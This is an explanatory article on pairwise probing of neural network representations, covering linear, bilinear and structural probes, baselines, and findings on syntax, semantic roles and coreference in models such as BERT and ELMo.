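# Pairwise probing: from relations between words to relations inside other learned models

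## What it means to probe a pair of representations

A pairwise probe is a small statistical model that takes two internal vectors from a trained neural network, one for each of two items in the network's input, and predicts how the items relate. Researchers developed the method on language models, where the items are words and the relations are grammatical or semantic, such as whether a noun is the subject of a verb or whether a name and a pronoun refer to the same person. They have since applied it to models of program code, images, proteins, genomes and chess. In most of these cases, nobody trained the network on the relation itself. A language model, for example, learns to predict words from text with no grammar labels. If a simple probe can still recover grammar from the model's vectors, that is at least a hint that the model learned some grammar as a by-product of learning to predict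 words.

### From input to vectors

A network of this kind splits its input into units, which are words or pieces of words in a language model, small square patches in an image model, and amino acids in a protein model. Each unit starts with a vector, which is a list of numbers, and each layer of the network computes a new vector for every unit from the vectors in the layer below. These vectors are the model's representations, or embeddings. BERT-large, a 2018 language model used in much of the early probing work, has 24 layers and vectors of 1,024 numbers, so a sentence of five units yields 120 vectors in addition to the starting ones.

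Word2Vec, from 2013, gave each word in the vocabulary one fixed vector. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, explains that such a vector cannot vary with context or separate two words that share a spelling. Newer models, as the online explainer *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* describes them, map a whole text $(w_1, \dots, w_N)$ to a sequence of vectors $(h_1, \dots, h_N)$, so each word's vector depends on the other words too. A fixed vector for "car" is the same in every sentence, so it cannot hold information about which verb "car" belongs to in a particular one.

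Virtually all current language models are transformers, in which attention is the component that moves information between units. Attention computes a score from the vectors of two units, and that score sets how much one unit contributes to the other's next vector.

### Training and scoring a probe

Belinkov (2021) gives the general definition of probing in *Probing Classifiers*. An original model $f$, trained on its own task, produces a representation $f_l(x)$ of the input $x$ at layer $l$. The probe is a second model $g$ that maps $f_l(x)$ to a property $z$, such as a word's part of speech. A separate dataset pairs inputs with the correct values of $z$.

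The experimenter runs the annotated inputs through $f$, collects the vectors from one layer, and trains the probe $g$ to predict the labels from them. The weights of $f$ stay frozen, because otherwise a good score might reflect what $f$ learned from the new labels. The experimenter then tests the probe on held-out data, and usually repeats this for every layer, since a property can be easier to extract from a middle layer than from the last one.

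Language models often split a word into several pieces, each with its own vector, but grammar annotations apply to whole words. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, averaged the vectors of each word's pieces, and *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) does the same.

A probe's score means little without a baseline, the score available without the trained model's representations. Belinkov gives the example of a probe that reaches 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, probed image models for whether two patches belong to the same object. In their data, always answering "different" is correct 72.6% of the time, so an accuracy of 76% would be a poor result.

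A probe also differs from an ordinary classifier in that it is supposed to measure how easily a property can be decoded from the vectors, not just to be accurate. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) raises the worry that a larger probe may "learn the task" itself, in which case its accuracy is weaker evidence about the model. Researchers therefore tend to prefer small probes. For this reason, Liu, Gardner and colleagues (2019) chose a linear model as their standard probe in *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations*, whose test suite included some of the first systematic tasks on word pairs.

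### Why a relation takes two vectors

Dependency grammar describes a sentence by links between single words, each running from a head to a modifier (or dependent). Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Dependency Parsing*, call the head the central organising word of the two. In *Maria sold her old car*, *sold* is the head of *Maria*, its subject, and of *car*, its object, while *car* is the head of *her* and *old*. Every word has exactly one head except *sold*, the root, which has none. Exactly one path leads from the root to each other word, so the structure is a tree, called the dependency tree.

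Coreference is another kind of link. Two expressions corefer when they stand for the same person or thing, as *Maria* and *her* do on the natural reading. *Coreference Resolution and Entity Linking* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) introduces the topic as "knowing who is being talked about". The dependency tree has no direct link between *Maria* and *her*.

A probe can predict that *old* is an adjective from the vector for that word alone, but whether *old* modifies *car* depends on both words. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) defines the task of predicting dependency links with one output per word, the position of that word's head. The natural way to find that position is still to score the word paired with each candidate head and choose the candidate with the best score.

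The order of the pair matters for some relations and not for others. Coreference is symmetric, so if *Maria* corefers with *her*, then *her* corefers with *Maria*. Headship is directed, since *sold* is the head of *car* but not the reverse. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (Cao, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a probe reflects this difference by exchanging the two words and checking its new prediction. The prediction should stay the same for opposites such as *day* and *night*, but should flip to the reverse relation for *robin* and *bird*, because *bird* names the broader category.

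Other relations have degrees, which a yes-or-no probe doesn't capture. For example, the distance between two words in a tree is the number of links on the path between them, so *Maria* and *old* are three apart (by way of *sold* and *car*). *Her* and *old* are adjacent in the sentence but two apart in the tree.

### Three ways to score a pair

Write $x$ and $y$ for the two representations, each a list of $d$ numbers. Liu and colleagues join three lists end to end, $[x, y, x \odot y]$, where $\odot$ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry, and put a linear layer on top:

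$$s(x,y) = u \cdot x + v \cdot y + w \cdot (x \odot y) + c$$

Training sets the weight vectors $u$, $v$, $w$ and the constant $c$. For a yes-or-no relation, a score above zero means "related". To choose among several relations, the probe uses a separate set of these weights for each one and picks the relation with the highest score.

This probe is cheap, with 3,073 weights per score when $d$ is 1,024, but it handles direction in a limited way. Swapping the two units changes the score by

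$$s(x,y) - s(y,x) = (u - v) \cdot (x - y)$$

and the product has dropped out. Whatever the probe learns about direction must therefore come from the two units taken separately. It can learn that verbs tend to be heads and adjectives tend to be modifiers. It cannot learn a direction that depends on the particular combination. The product also matches each entry of $x$ only with the same entry of $y$.

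A bilinear probe removes both restrictions:

$$s(x,y) = x^T W y + b = \sum_{i,j} W_{ij}\, x_i\, y_j + b$$

Every entry of $x$ now multiplies every entry of $y$, and the matrix $W$ holds a weight for each combination. Some vision papers call this form quadratic. At $d = 1{,}024$, $W$ has just over a million weights. Li and colleagues reduce this number by building $W$ from two much smaller matrices.

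Any $W$ is the sum of a symmetric part, which gives the same score in either order, and an antisymmetric part, whose contribution changes sign when the units are swapped. A symmetric relation needs only the symmetric part, so Li and colleagues constrain their probes to be symmetric. For a directed relation, the antisymmetric part distinguishes $(x,y)$ from $(y,x)$.

Cao and colleagues interpret the bilinear score geometrically. For a fixed target word $x$, $W^T x$ is a direction in the space of representations, and the score of any other word $y$ depends on how far $y$ lies along that direction. Each target word therefore defines its own flat boundary, and the probe succeeds if the related words fall on one side of it.

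The bilinear form is popular for two other reasons. First, parsers, the programs that compute dependency trees, already used it. The scoring function that Jurafsky and Martin describe is a bilinear term plus a linear term on the joined vectors, and they say its purpose is to learn "multiplicative interactions". Second, attention scores are also bilinear, so a later attention layer could plausibly compute a relation that a bilinear probe finds, although the resemblance does not show that any layer does. O'Desky (2026), in *On attention heads and bilinear forms*, directly studies the symmetric and antisymmetric parts of the forms inside trained language models.

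The structural probe of Hewitt and Manning predicts a distance:

$$d_B(x,y)^2 = \|B(x - y)\|^2$$

The matrix $B$ maps the difference between the two vectors into another space, often a smaller one, and the probe takes the squared length of the result. (Squared distances turn out to fit trees better than plain ones.) Training adjusts $B$ to shrink the gap between this number and the tree distance, averaged over all pairs of words in a sentence. With $A = B^T B$, the formula expands to

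$$x^T A x + y^T A y - 2\,x^T A y$$

which has a bilinear term inside it, tied to two terms that measure each vector alone. The tie costs flexibility. The result is never negative, is the same in both orders, and is zero for identical vectors, so it cannot say which of two linked words is the head. Hewitt and Manning train a second probe for depth in the tree, and the deeper of two linked words is then the modifier.

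Reviewers of Hewitt and Manning's paper suggested simply probing for headship with a bilinear score. Hewitt and Manning agreed that this was possible, and that a deep network would almost certainly parse more accurately than their method. But they wanted to test a stricter hypothesis, in which a single linear map has to get the distance right for every pair of words at once. That seems fair, because a probe that can fail in more ways is more informative when it succeeds.

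### Why adding scores cannot detect sameness

It is tempting to leave out the multiplication, join the two vectors and apply a linear layer. The resulting probe is additive:

$$s(x,y) = u \cdot x + v \cdot y + c$$

Suppose it has to detect whether two units have the same value of some feature, and let $a$ and $b$ be the vectors for two different values. The "same" pairs are $(a,a)$ and $(b,b)$, and the "different" pairs are $(a,b)$ and $(b,a)$. Add up the scores of the "same" pairs:

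$$s(a,a) + s(b,b) = u \cdot a + v \cdot a + u \cdot b + v \cdot b + 2c = s(a,b) + s(b,a)$$

The two sums are equal for any weights. If both "same" pairs score above zero, the left side is positive, so at least one "different" pair must also score above zero. The probe therefore gets at most three of the four pairs right. Moving the threshold does not help, because that only changes $c$. A more powerful network on each side does not help either, because the same terms cancel when any functions $p(x)$ and $q(y)$ replace $u \cdot x$ and $v \cdot y$, as long as the last step is to add them. One multiplication is enough to separate "same" from "different" pairs. If the feature is $+1$ or $-1$, the product of the two values is $+1$ for "same" and $-1$ for "different".

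The argument also holds for real pairs, which are rarely identical vectors. For any two pairs $(x_1, y_1)$ and $(x_2, y_2)$, exchanging partners leaves the total additive score unchanged. Levy, Remus and colleagues (2015) encountered the resulting problem with fixed word vectors in *Do Supervised Distributional Methods Really Learn Lexical Inference Relations?*. Their classifiers had to recognise pairs such as *cat* and *animal*, where the first word implies the second. When the researchers recombined words from true pairs into false ones like *banana* and *animal*, the classifiers accepted the false pairs at about 0.935 times the rate at which they accepted true ones. The classifiers had learned which words are likely categories, but almost nothing about whether the first word implied the second.

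Levy and colleagues traced this to the missing interaction between $x$ and $y$. They were wrong to extend this diagnosis to polynomial classifiers, since a quadratic classifier on joined vectors does multiply entries of $x$ by entries of $y$ and can express a bilinear score. As a remedy, they explicitly added the similarity of the two words to the classifier, which cut the ratio to 0.618 but improved overall performance only slightly. Comparing two vectors does not help much if the vectors lack the relevant information.

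An additive probe is a useful baseline because it can still beat chance by capturing what each unit predicts by itself. Its failures are harder to interpret. Li and colleagues found that bilinear probes clearly outperformed an additive one at detecting patches of the same object, and took this to suggest that the image model encodes the relation in quadratic form. The proof gives a reason for caution, because an additive probe could not compare patches' object labels even if every patch carried a clean one. It would therefore score about as poorly however the model stored the information.

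### What a success could mean

When a pairwise probe succeeds, the relation may be in the model, in the probe, or in something simpler that correlates with the relation. According to *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, probing addresses only a proxy question, whether the model encodes a phenomenon "in a manner extractable by my probe". Belinkov stresses that even a clear positive result does not show whether the model uses the information to compute its output.

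The probe may also have succeeded by memorising which words tend to go together in its training data. Researchers check for this with control tasks, which pair the same inputs with random labels.

The simpler factor is often the hardest to rule out. In *Maria sold her old car*, a rule that links every word to its neighbour finds two of the four dependency links without any grammar. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) starts by noting that it is unclear whether syntactic probes pick up abstract syntax or "other, heuristic or statistical factors". A similar doubt arises with image models. *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* (2026) reports that the same-object signal weakens as two patches of one object lie further apart, even with object size held fixed. The signal levels off above zero, so distance does not explain all of it, but a probe tested mostly on nearby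 patches would look better at finding objects than it is.

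## Word pairs in a sentence: grammar, roles and coreference

Two studies from 2019 set the pattern for pairwise probing of language models. Liu and colleagues tested linear probes on pairs of words, one layer at a time. In *What Do You Learn from Context?*, Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019) moved from words to phrases, covered more kinds of relation, and put more work into baselines. Both groups cite Belinkov's 2018 doctoral thesis as a forerunner. Belinkov had found dependency relations between pairs of words in the vectors of neural translation systems. Liu and colleagues adopted the thesis's input format, which joins the two words' vectors with their entry-by-entry product.

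### Finding a link and naming it

Liu and colleagues divided the problem into two tasks. In arc prediction, the probe receives two words from a sentence and predicts whether one is the head of the other. In arc classification, it receives a head and its modifier and classifies the relation between them, such as subject or object. For *old* and *car* in *Maria sold her old car*, the correct arc prediction is that *car* is the head of *old*, and the correct arc classification is that *old* is an adjective modifying *car*.

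Arc prediction needs negative examples, and how they are chosen largely determines how hard the task is. The five words of the example form 20 ordered pairs, only four of which are dependency links, so a probe that always predicted "no link" would be right 80% of the time. Liu and colleagues instead made one false pair for every true one by replacing the modifier's head with a random other word from the same sentence, so *(car, old)* might yield *(Maria, old)*. On these balanced pairs, always predicting "no link" is right 50% of the time.

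In this design, each modifier appears in as many true pairs as false ones, so a probe can't beat chance using the modifier's vector alone, and the topic of the sentence doesn't help either. The probe can still beat chance by learning which kinds of word tend to be heads, since *sold* is the head of two words and *her* is the head of none. It can also use any information about word position in the vectors, because *old* is right next to its head, while a random word in a long sentence is usually further away.

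Random wrong heads are also fairly easy to reject. Suppose a probe makes one error in ten on true and false pairs alike. In a 20-word sentence each modifier has 18 wrong candidates, so the probe would accept nearly two wrong heads per word. A score of 90 on arc prediction therefore doesn't mean the probe would find the right head for 90% of words.

For coreference, Liu and colleagues kept the later of two coreferring words and replaced the earlier one with another word from earlier in the text that refers to a different entity. This at least prevents the probe from succeeding just by telling entities from non-entities.

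### How the scores change with depth

The table gives the linear probe's scores on selected layers of BERT-large. The syntactic links come from the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of hand-parsed English. Semantic arcs connect words by their roles in the sentence's meaning rather than its grammar. GloVe is a set of fixed word vectors, so its row shows how well a probe scores without context.

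| Layer | Arc prediction | Arc classification | Semantic arc prediction | Coreference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 74.1 | 77.5 | 68.9 | 73.0 |
| 0 | 82.2 | 83.6 | 79.0 | 73.8 |
| 4 | 83.6 | 91.4 | 78.4 | 73.0 |
| 8 | 85.4 | 94.2 | 80.6 | 75.9 |
| 12 | 86.8 | 95.0 | 84.0 | 75.1 |
| 16 | 89.4 | 96.2 | 87.8 | 75.2 |
| 17 | 89.6 | 96.0 | 88.1 | 75.9 |
| 21 | 86.5 | 94.2 | 83.9 | 81.1 |
| 24 | 83.2 | 91.1 | 78.2 | 79.4 |

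The best single layer beats GloVe by 15.5 points on arc prediction, 18.7 on arc classification and 8.1 on coreference. This comparison favors BERT, because GloVe's vectors have 300 numbers against BERT-large's 1,024, which gives the probe fewer weights, and the two sets of vectors come from different training. Layer 0 is a fairer baseline, since it holds BERT's own vectors before attention has mixed in any other words. Compared with layer 0, context adds only 7.4 points on arc prediction, about half the gap with GloVe. Position may explain part of the difference between GloVe and layer 0, because BERT adds a code for each word's place in the sentence to its input, and linked words tend to be close together. ELMo, a 2018 recurrent language model whose starting vectors carry no position code, scores 78.3 at layer 0.

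Arc classification, which names the relation between two linked words, improves much earlier in the network than arc prediction, which finds the links. By layer 4, arc classification has made 62% of its total gain over layer 0, and arc prediction only 18%. That makes sense, because the relation between a linked adjective and noun is usually obvious from their parts of speech, whereas which of several nouns the adjective belongs to depends on the rest of the sentence.

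After layer 17, arc prediction falls again, and the last layer scores just one point above layer 0, so probing only the output of BERT-large would suggest that it contains hardly more information about headship than the input. Liu and colleagues put this down to a trade-off between specialising a fixed-size vector for the training task and keeping it generally useful. They tested this on ELMo models by retraining the final word-prediction step on each layer. Layers that predicted words better did worse on the probing tasks. For transformers, the best layer varied by task, and a learned weighted average of all layers usually did slightly better than any single one (90.1 on arc prediction for BERT-large).

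The coreference score, by contrast, hardly changes for 17 layers, then climbs from 75.9 to 80.5 within two. BERT-base, the 12-layer version, never scores above 76.9 on any single layer, and the contextual layers of the original ELMo score below GloVe. Liu and colleagues concluded that the models of the time captured little transferable information about entities and coreference. A context-free baseline of 73 is surprisingly high for this task. Presumably many coreferring expressions repeat the same name. The product term can detect this because multiplying a vector by itself never gives a negative entry.

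A low score can mean that the vectors lack the information or the probe is too weak to extract it. Liu and colleagues tried to separate these explanations on some single-word tasks by comparing a larger probe with one that could also read the vectors of the surrounding words. On recognising names, both improved on the linear probe by about the same amount, so the linear probe had probably been too small. On finding the parts joined by a word like *and*, reading the surrounding vectors helped far more, which suggests the single vectors lacked the information. They did not run this comparison on coreference.

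### From words to phrases: edge probing

To use one format for many linguistic tasks, Tenney and colleagues represent every annotation as a labelled edge, which consists of a span of text, usually a second span, and a set of labels. For a dependency, the spans are a word and its head, and the label is the relation. For coreference, the spans are two expressions such as *Maria* and *her*, and the label is true or false. Tasks about a single span, such as identifying the type of a named entity, use the same format without the second span.

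A span can have any length, so the probe first turns each span into one vector. It learns an importance weight for each word and takes a weighted average of the vectors inside the span. It then joins the two span vectors end to end and passes them through a two-layer network that gives a separate yes-or-no answer for each label. This network is not additive, because its hidden layer can combine features of both spans. The probe uses only the language model's vectors inside the two spans, so any information it has about the rest of the sentence must already be in those vectors.

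The experimenter supplies the correct spans, so most of the pairwise tasks are arc classification. The exception is coreference, for which Tenney and colleagues used every pair of expressions without a coreference link as a negative example. They report F1, which combines the share of the probe's positive answers that are correct with the share of true cases it finds.

Several of the tasks concern meaning. Semantic role labelling identifies who did what, so *Maria* is labelled as the seller and *car* as the thing sold. These are core roles, and other roles include purpose and cause. Proto-role labelling identifies finer properties, such as whether the seller was aware of the event or whether the car changed state. The SemEval task covers real-world relations between two things mentioned, such as cause and effect. Winograd coreference uses pronouns that can be resolved only by meaning, like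 *they* in "Characters entertain audiences because they want people to be happy".

| Task | Word vectors without context | BERT-large | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependencies | 80.2 | 95.4 | 15.2 |
| Core roles | 76.3 | 94.6 | 18.3 |
| Other roles | 76.9 | 86.9 | 10.0 |
| Coreference, ordinary text | 75.7 | 91.4 | 15.7 |
| Coreference, Winograd | 53.0 | 61.4 | 8.4 |
| Proto-roles, newspaper text | 79.6 | 85.8 | 6.2 |
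| Proto-roles, web text | 81.6 | 84.1 | 2.5 |
| SemEval relations | 56.2 | 82.4 | 26.2 |

Tenney and colleagues concluded that context helps more with syntax than with semantics. This fits the ELMo results well, where context added 13.6 points on dependencies and 8.7 on ordinary coreference, but it fits BERT-large less well because the two gains are about equal. The proto-role results support the conclusion, and so does the gap between core and other roles, because core roles follow grammar closely (a subject is usually the one who acts).

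The Winograd result is weak evidence either way, because the 95% confidence interval for BERT-large is about ±6 points and individual runs ranged from the mid-50s to the high 60s. BERT-large may have learned something about these pronouns, but an F1 of 61 is low.

### What the baselines rule out

*Sold* and *car* make a plausible verb and object in almost any sentence, so a probe can often guess their relation from the words alone. Testing the probe on word vectors without context measures how well such guessing works. It scores 80.2 on dependencies, so only the part of the model's score above 80.2 can be evidence of what the model computes from context.

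Some of that remainder might come from the network's architecture and not from what it learned. Even a network with random weights mixes information from neighbouring words into each vector, and a probe can learn to use that information. Tenney and colleagues tested this by keeping ELMo's trained word vectors and replacing all the weights above them with random orthonormal matrices, which mix numbers without losing much information. This random network clearly beat the word vectors alone, but the learned weights accounted for over 70% of ELMo's total gain.

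The strength of a random baseline depends on which parts are random. Liu and colleagues left all of ELMo untrained, including the word vectors. Averaged over their target tasks, the upper layers of this untrained network scored about 39, far below GloVe at 60.6 and the best trained layer at 79.1. Much of the strength of Tenney and colleagues' random network therefore seems to have come from the trained word vectors it took as input, though the two results are not strictly comparable because Liu and colleagues used different tasks and a simpler probe.

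A third possibility is that the model has learned only about the immediate neighbourhood of each word. To test this, Tenney and colleagues gave the probe a small extra layer that reads the context-free vectors of one word on either side. Averaged over tasks, this closed 72% of the gap between the context-free vectors and full ELMo, and reading two words on either side closed 79%. On dependencies and core roles, the wider window reached 80–90% of ELMo's performance, apparently because a neighbouring word such as *the* or *by* settles most cases.

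This does not show that 72% of what ELMo encodes is local. The window layer was trained on the task's labels, while ELMo was trained without them, so the two may reach similar scores in different ways. Splitting the dependency scores by distance gives better evidence that ELMo encodes long-range information. ELMo's score is only 7 points lower for words with eight others between them than for adjacent words, while the scores of the window and random baselines fall much faster with distance.

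Another shortcut is to guess the relation from individual words in the sentence. If *caused* appears anywhere, for example, cause and effect is a good guess. A bag of words, which lists the sentence's words without their order, tests for this shortcut. Adding it to the context-free baseline captured more than 70% of ELMo's gain on SemEval relations, so that gain is one of the least convincing in the table above, even though it is the largest. The bag of words helped much less on most other tasks.

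### Do the layers form a pipeline?

Older language software often worked in stages, first tagging parts of speech, then parsing the grammar, finding names, assigning semantic roles and resolving coreference. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, argued that BERT's layers follow the same order. The claim became popular, and it is an example of how much a conclusion can depend on summarising a probe's results in one number.

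They used two such summaries. For the first, the probe receives a weighted average of all layers and learns the weights $s^{(\ell)}$ itself. The weights add up to 1, and their centre of gravity is

$$\sum_{\ell} \ell\, s^{(\ell)}$$

For the other summary, they trained a series of probes, each with access to one more layer than the last. If $\Delta^{(\ell)}$ is the improvement in score from adding layer $\ell$, the expected layer is

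$$\frac{\sum_{\ell \geq 1} \ell\, \Delta^{(\ell)}}{\sum_{\ell \geq 1} \Delta^{(\ell)}}$$

On both measures, they found information about parts of speech in the lowest layers of BERT-large, followed by phrases, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. Information about syntax was concentrated in a few layers, while information about proto-roles and SemEval relations was spread across nearly all of them.

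Tenney and colleagues allowed that some sentences may not go through the stages in order. In a sentence beginning "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", a probe on BERT-base's lower layers labelled *toronto* as a place. In higher layers, after the probe for roles had identified *toronto* as the thing smoked, the label changed to an organisation, the sports team. They also found that most examples could be solved in the first few layers, which they attributed to shallow shortcuts.

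Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, reproduced the order but disputed the explanation. Tasks differ in how much text a typical example covers, and examples that cover more text tend to need higher layers. A coreference link may span a long sentence, while a name takes up a few words. To check this, they sorted the examples by length and found that the expected layer was lower for dependencies than for names in every length range. The order reversed when the test data contained only long dependencies and short names.

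By varying the lengths in this way, Slobodkin and colleagues could obtain 196 different rankings of seven tasks. This seriously weakens the pipeline claim but doesn't refute it, because seven tasks allow 5,040 rankings and the data excluded most of them. The tasks seem to have some real order that length doesn't explain.

Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, criticised the summary statistics themselves. The expected layer correlates strongly with the pipeline order ($r = 0.933$), but the centre of gravity hardly does ($r = 0.319$, not statistically significant). The expected layer can also mislead. If a task gains 10 points at layer 2 and 5 points at layer 20, its expected layer is 8, although its score did not change there. A task that improves evenly across all 24 layers has an expected layer of 12.5, so it looks later than a task that the first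 few layers solve, even though it has no particular location. According to Niu and colleagues, the most semantic tasks have this problem. They consider the pipeline claim inconclusive at best, and the same data equally consistent with syntax and semantics running in parallel through the layers, with semantics more evenly distributed.

Liu and colleagues' layer scores support the same conclusion. Coreference peaks late, at layer 21 of BERT-large, but syntactic and semantic arc prediction both peak at layer 17, and semantic arc classification peaks one layer before syntactic arc classification. If BERT processed grammar fully before meaning, the semantic scores should peak later than the syntactic ones.

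### Different labels for the same relation

All these results also depend on the linguistic theory used to define the labels. Kuznetsov and Gurevych (2020), in *A Matter of Framing*, tested how much the choice of theory matters for semantic roles, where researchers have annotated the same sentences in several ways. PropBank uses a few numbered roles and stays close to grammar. VerbNet has about 30 roles with fixed meanings, such as agent or instrument, and groups verbs into classes. FrameNet describes types of situation, such as a commercial purchase, each with its own roles. The English data contained 5 PropBank labels, 23 VerbNet labels and 189 FrameNet labels.

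Kuznetsov and Gurevych probed multilingual BERT and let the probe learn separate layer weights for the verb and its participant. The participant's weights were similar under PropBank, VerbNet and FrameNet, and resembled those for dependencies. For the verb, the probe used the same layers as for dependencies when the labels came from PropBank, but lower layers that hold information about the word itself when they came from VerbNet or FrameNet. This is reasonable, because a FrameNet role depends on the kind of situation the verb describes. The layers a probe uses for semantic roles can therefore change with the labelling scheme, even for one model on one set of sentences.

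In German, the PropBank labels behaved like VerbNet and FrameNet labels. Kuznetsov and Gurevych traced this to the corpus's creators, who had converted FrameNet annotations into PropBank style and kept the numbering consistent within each type of situation. The probe had detected a difference in how two teams used nominally the same scheme.

Their probe was also simpler than Tenney and colleagues'. It mapped the two word vectors to the labels with no hidden layer, which makes it additive, yet it labelled 95% of English dependencies and 96% of PropBank roles correctly. An additive probe cannot compare two words, so the separate vectors must already contain much of the information about the relation. For example, the vector for *Maria* might encode that it is the subject of something. A high score on arc classification is therefore poor evidence that a model represents the *pair*. Arc prediction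 is a better test, provided the wrong candidates are plausible enough.

### What has held up on newer models

Nearly all of the evidence so far comes from BERT and ELMo, and that was true of the field as a whole for years. Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026), in *The Grammar of Transformers*, reviewed 337 articles published up to July 2025 and found that BERT and its variants supplied 58% of the results. They conclude that transformer language models encode a nontrivial amount of syntax. They also report that probing has declined: their database has 27 probing studies of BERT-like models for 2022 and 11 for 2023. They suspect that awareness of probing's limitations is one reason.

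Recent studies still use these tasks. *Do We Really Need GNNs with Explicit Structural Modeling?* (2025) uses the eight types of edge-probing task. *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (2026) tests small, large and compressed models on nearly 200 probing datasets, including some for semantic roles and coreference.

The method needs one adjustment for most current language models. BERT's vectors reflect the words on both sides, but these models compute each vector only from the word itself and the words before it. In *old car*, the vector for *old* can't depend on *car*. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (2026), which probes three sizes of Meta's LLaMA 3 for parallels between texts, therefore uses the vector of a phrase's last word piece, the only one that can reflect the whole phrase.

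This restriction should hurt pairwise probes less than probes of single words, because the vector of the later word in each pair can reflect both words. Liu and colleagues' results fit that expectation. OpenAI's first GPT model, which reads left to right, scored 11 points below the equally deep BERT-base on assigning detailed grammatical categories to single words, but less than 2 points below it on arc prediction. The two models also differ in other ways, including their training data, so this is only suggestive.

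*Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) applies linear methods to DeepSeek-V3, Qwen2-7b and Gemma3-12b and finds that syntax and semantics separate to some extent. It describes the pipeline claim, that syntax is followed by semantics, as the emerging consensus but confirms it only "partially".

Newer models also encode grammatical structure as described by a theory other than the usual dependency grammar. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* tests 13 models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families against a theory in which sentences consist of nested units called phases. It compares clauses with different numbers of phases. In the median model, the effect predicted for finite clauses, such as *that she left*, was significant in 94% of layers. The smaller effect predicted for infinitive clauses was weaker, and in three models it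 was near zero or slightly negative.

The results on semantic roles have held up less well. Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) object in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* that ordinary text contains few hard cases. In *the ball was kicked by the boy*, common sense is enough to identify the kicker. They used sentences in which either participant could plausibly act, such as *the lawyer saved the author*. They compared each with a passive version that keeps the roles, *the author was saved by the lawyer*, and a version with the same grammar that swaps them, *the author saved the lawyer*.

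In BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 and the 8-billion-parameter Persimmon, the overall similarity of two sentence vectors reflected grammar rather than roles, unlike human judgements of the same sentences. Denning and colleagues then searched for groups of numbers within the vectors that might encode the roles, but found little.

This weakens Tenney and colleagues' result on core roles but does not overturn it. BERT-large scores 18 points higher than their context-free baseline, which already includes common-sense plausibility because it has access to the words *ball* and *boy*. The gap could still come from a rule of thumb such as "the noun before the verb acts", which works for most English sentences. Denning and colleagues also mainly used one vector for the whole sentence, taken from a special token at the start in BERT and from the full stop in the other models, whereas Tenney and colleagues' edge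 probe reads the vectors of the verb and its participant. Some of the models' attention heads, the components that score pairs of words, did track who did what to whom regardless of the sentence's grammar.

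## Whole parse trees read from distances between words

The probes in the last section take one pair of words at a time, so their predictions for a sentence may not form a parse tree. Such a probe could predict two heads for *old*, or none. Hewitt and Manning's structural probe instead has to fit the distances between all the words of a sentence at once.

### From distances to a tree

In the sentence *the cat chased mice*, *chased* is the root, *cat* and *mice* are its modifiers, and *the* modifies *cat*. In the tree, *the* is one link from *cat*, two from *chased* and three from *mice*. The distances between all pairs of words determine the tree, except for the direction of its links, because the linked pairs are exactly those at distance 1.

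Raw distances between the model's vectors would be a poor match, since, as *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* points out, the vectors have to hold much more than syntax. The probe's matrix $B$ therefore keeps only the useful directions. With $h_i$ for the vector of word $w_i$ and $d_T$ for tree distance, training looks for the $B$ that minimises

$$\sum_{s} \frac{1}{|s|^2} \sum_{i,j} \left|\, d_T(w_i, w_j) - \|B(h_i - h_j)\|^2 \,\right|$$

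The outer sum runs over the training sentences, and $|s|$ is the number of words in sentence $s$. A sentence twice as long has about four times as many pairs, so dividing by $|s|^2$ stops long sentences from dominating the sum.

On a new sentence, the probe computes the squared distance for every pair and then builds the minimum spanning tree, which connects all the words using the smallest total distance. One way to build it is to go through the pairs from closest to furthest and link each pair unless a path already connects the two words. Suppose the probe gives these distances for the example:

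| Pair | True distance | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| the, cat | 1 | 0.9 |
| chased, mice | 1 | 1.1 |
| cat, chased | 1 | 1.3 |
| the, chased | 2 | 1.8 |
| cat, mice | 2 | 2.2 |
| the, mice | 3 | 2.5 |

The first three pairs connect all four words, so the procedure stops there with the correct tree, even though none of the predictions is exact.

The usual score is the undirected unlabelled attachment score (UUAS), the share of true links that appear in the predicted tree. It is less strict than the training loss because the predicted tree depends only on the order of the distances.

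### The original results

Hewitt and Manning tested the probe on the Penn Treebank and compared the trained models with several baselines.

| What the tree comes from | UUAS |
|---|---|
| ELMo's word vectors without context | 26.8 |
| Linking each word to the next, with no vectors | 48.9 |
| Context-free vectors, averaged with those of nearby words | 51.7 |
| Context-free vectors, passed through an untrained network | 59.8 |
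| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 |

Linking each word to the next finds almost half of the links in the parse tree, so a UUAS of 50 doesn't show that a model represents grammar. BERT-large beats the strongest baseline, the untrained network, by about 23 points, and this gap is the main evidence that training put syntax into the vectors. The low score of the context-free vectors also shows that the probe can't do much parsing by itself.

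### Why the distance is squared

Reif, Yuan and colleagues (2019) explained in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* that squared distance works better here because, unlike plain distance, it can represent any tree exactly.

To see this, give each link in the tree its own vector of length 1, with all these vectors perpendicular to one another. Put the root at 0, and place every other word at the sum of the link vectors on the path from the root. For *the cat chased mice*:

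- chased = $0$
- cat = $e_1$
- the = $e_1 + e_2$
- mice = $e_3$

Subtracting one word's position from another's cancels the vectors for any links that their paths from the root share. This leaves one vector, with a plus or minus sign, for each link on the path between the words. These vectors are perpendicular and have length 1, so by Pythagoras the squared distance between the words equals the number of links. The difference between *mice* and *the*, for instance, is $e_1 + e_2 - e_3$, which has squared length 3. The argument doesn't depend on grammar, so it also applies to the syntax tree of a program or an evolutionary tree of species.

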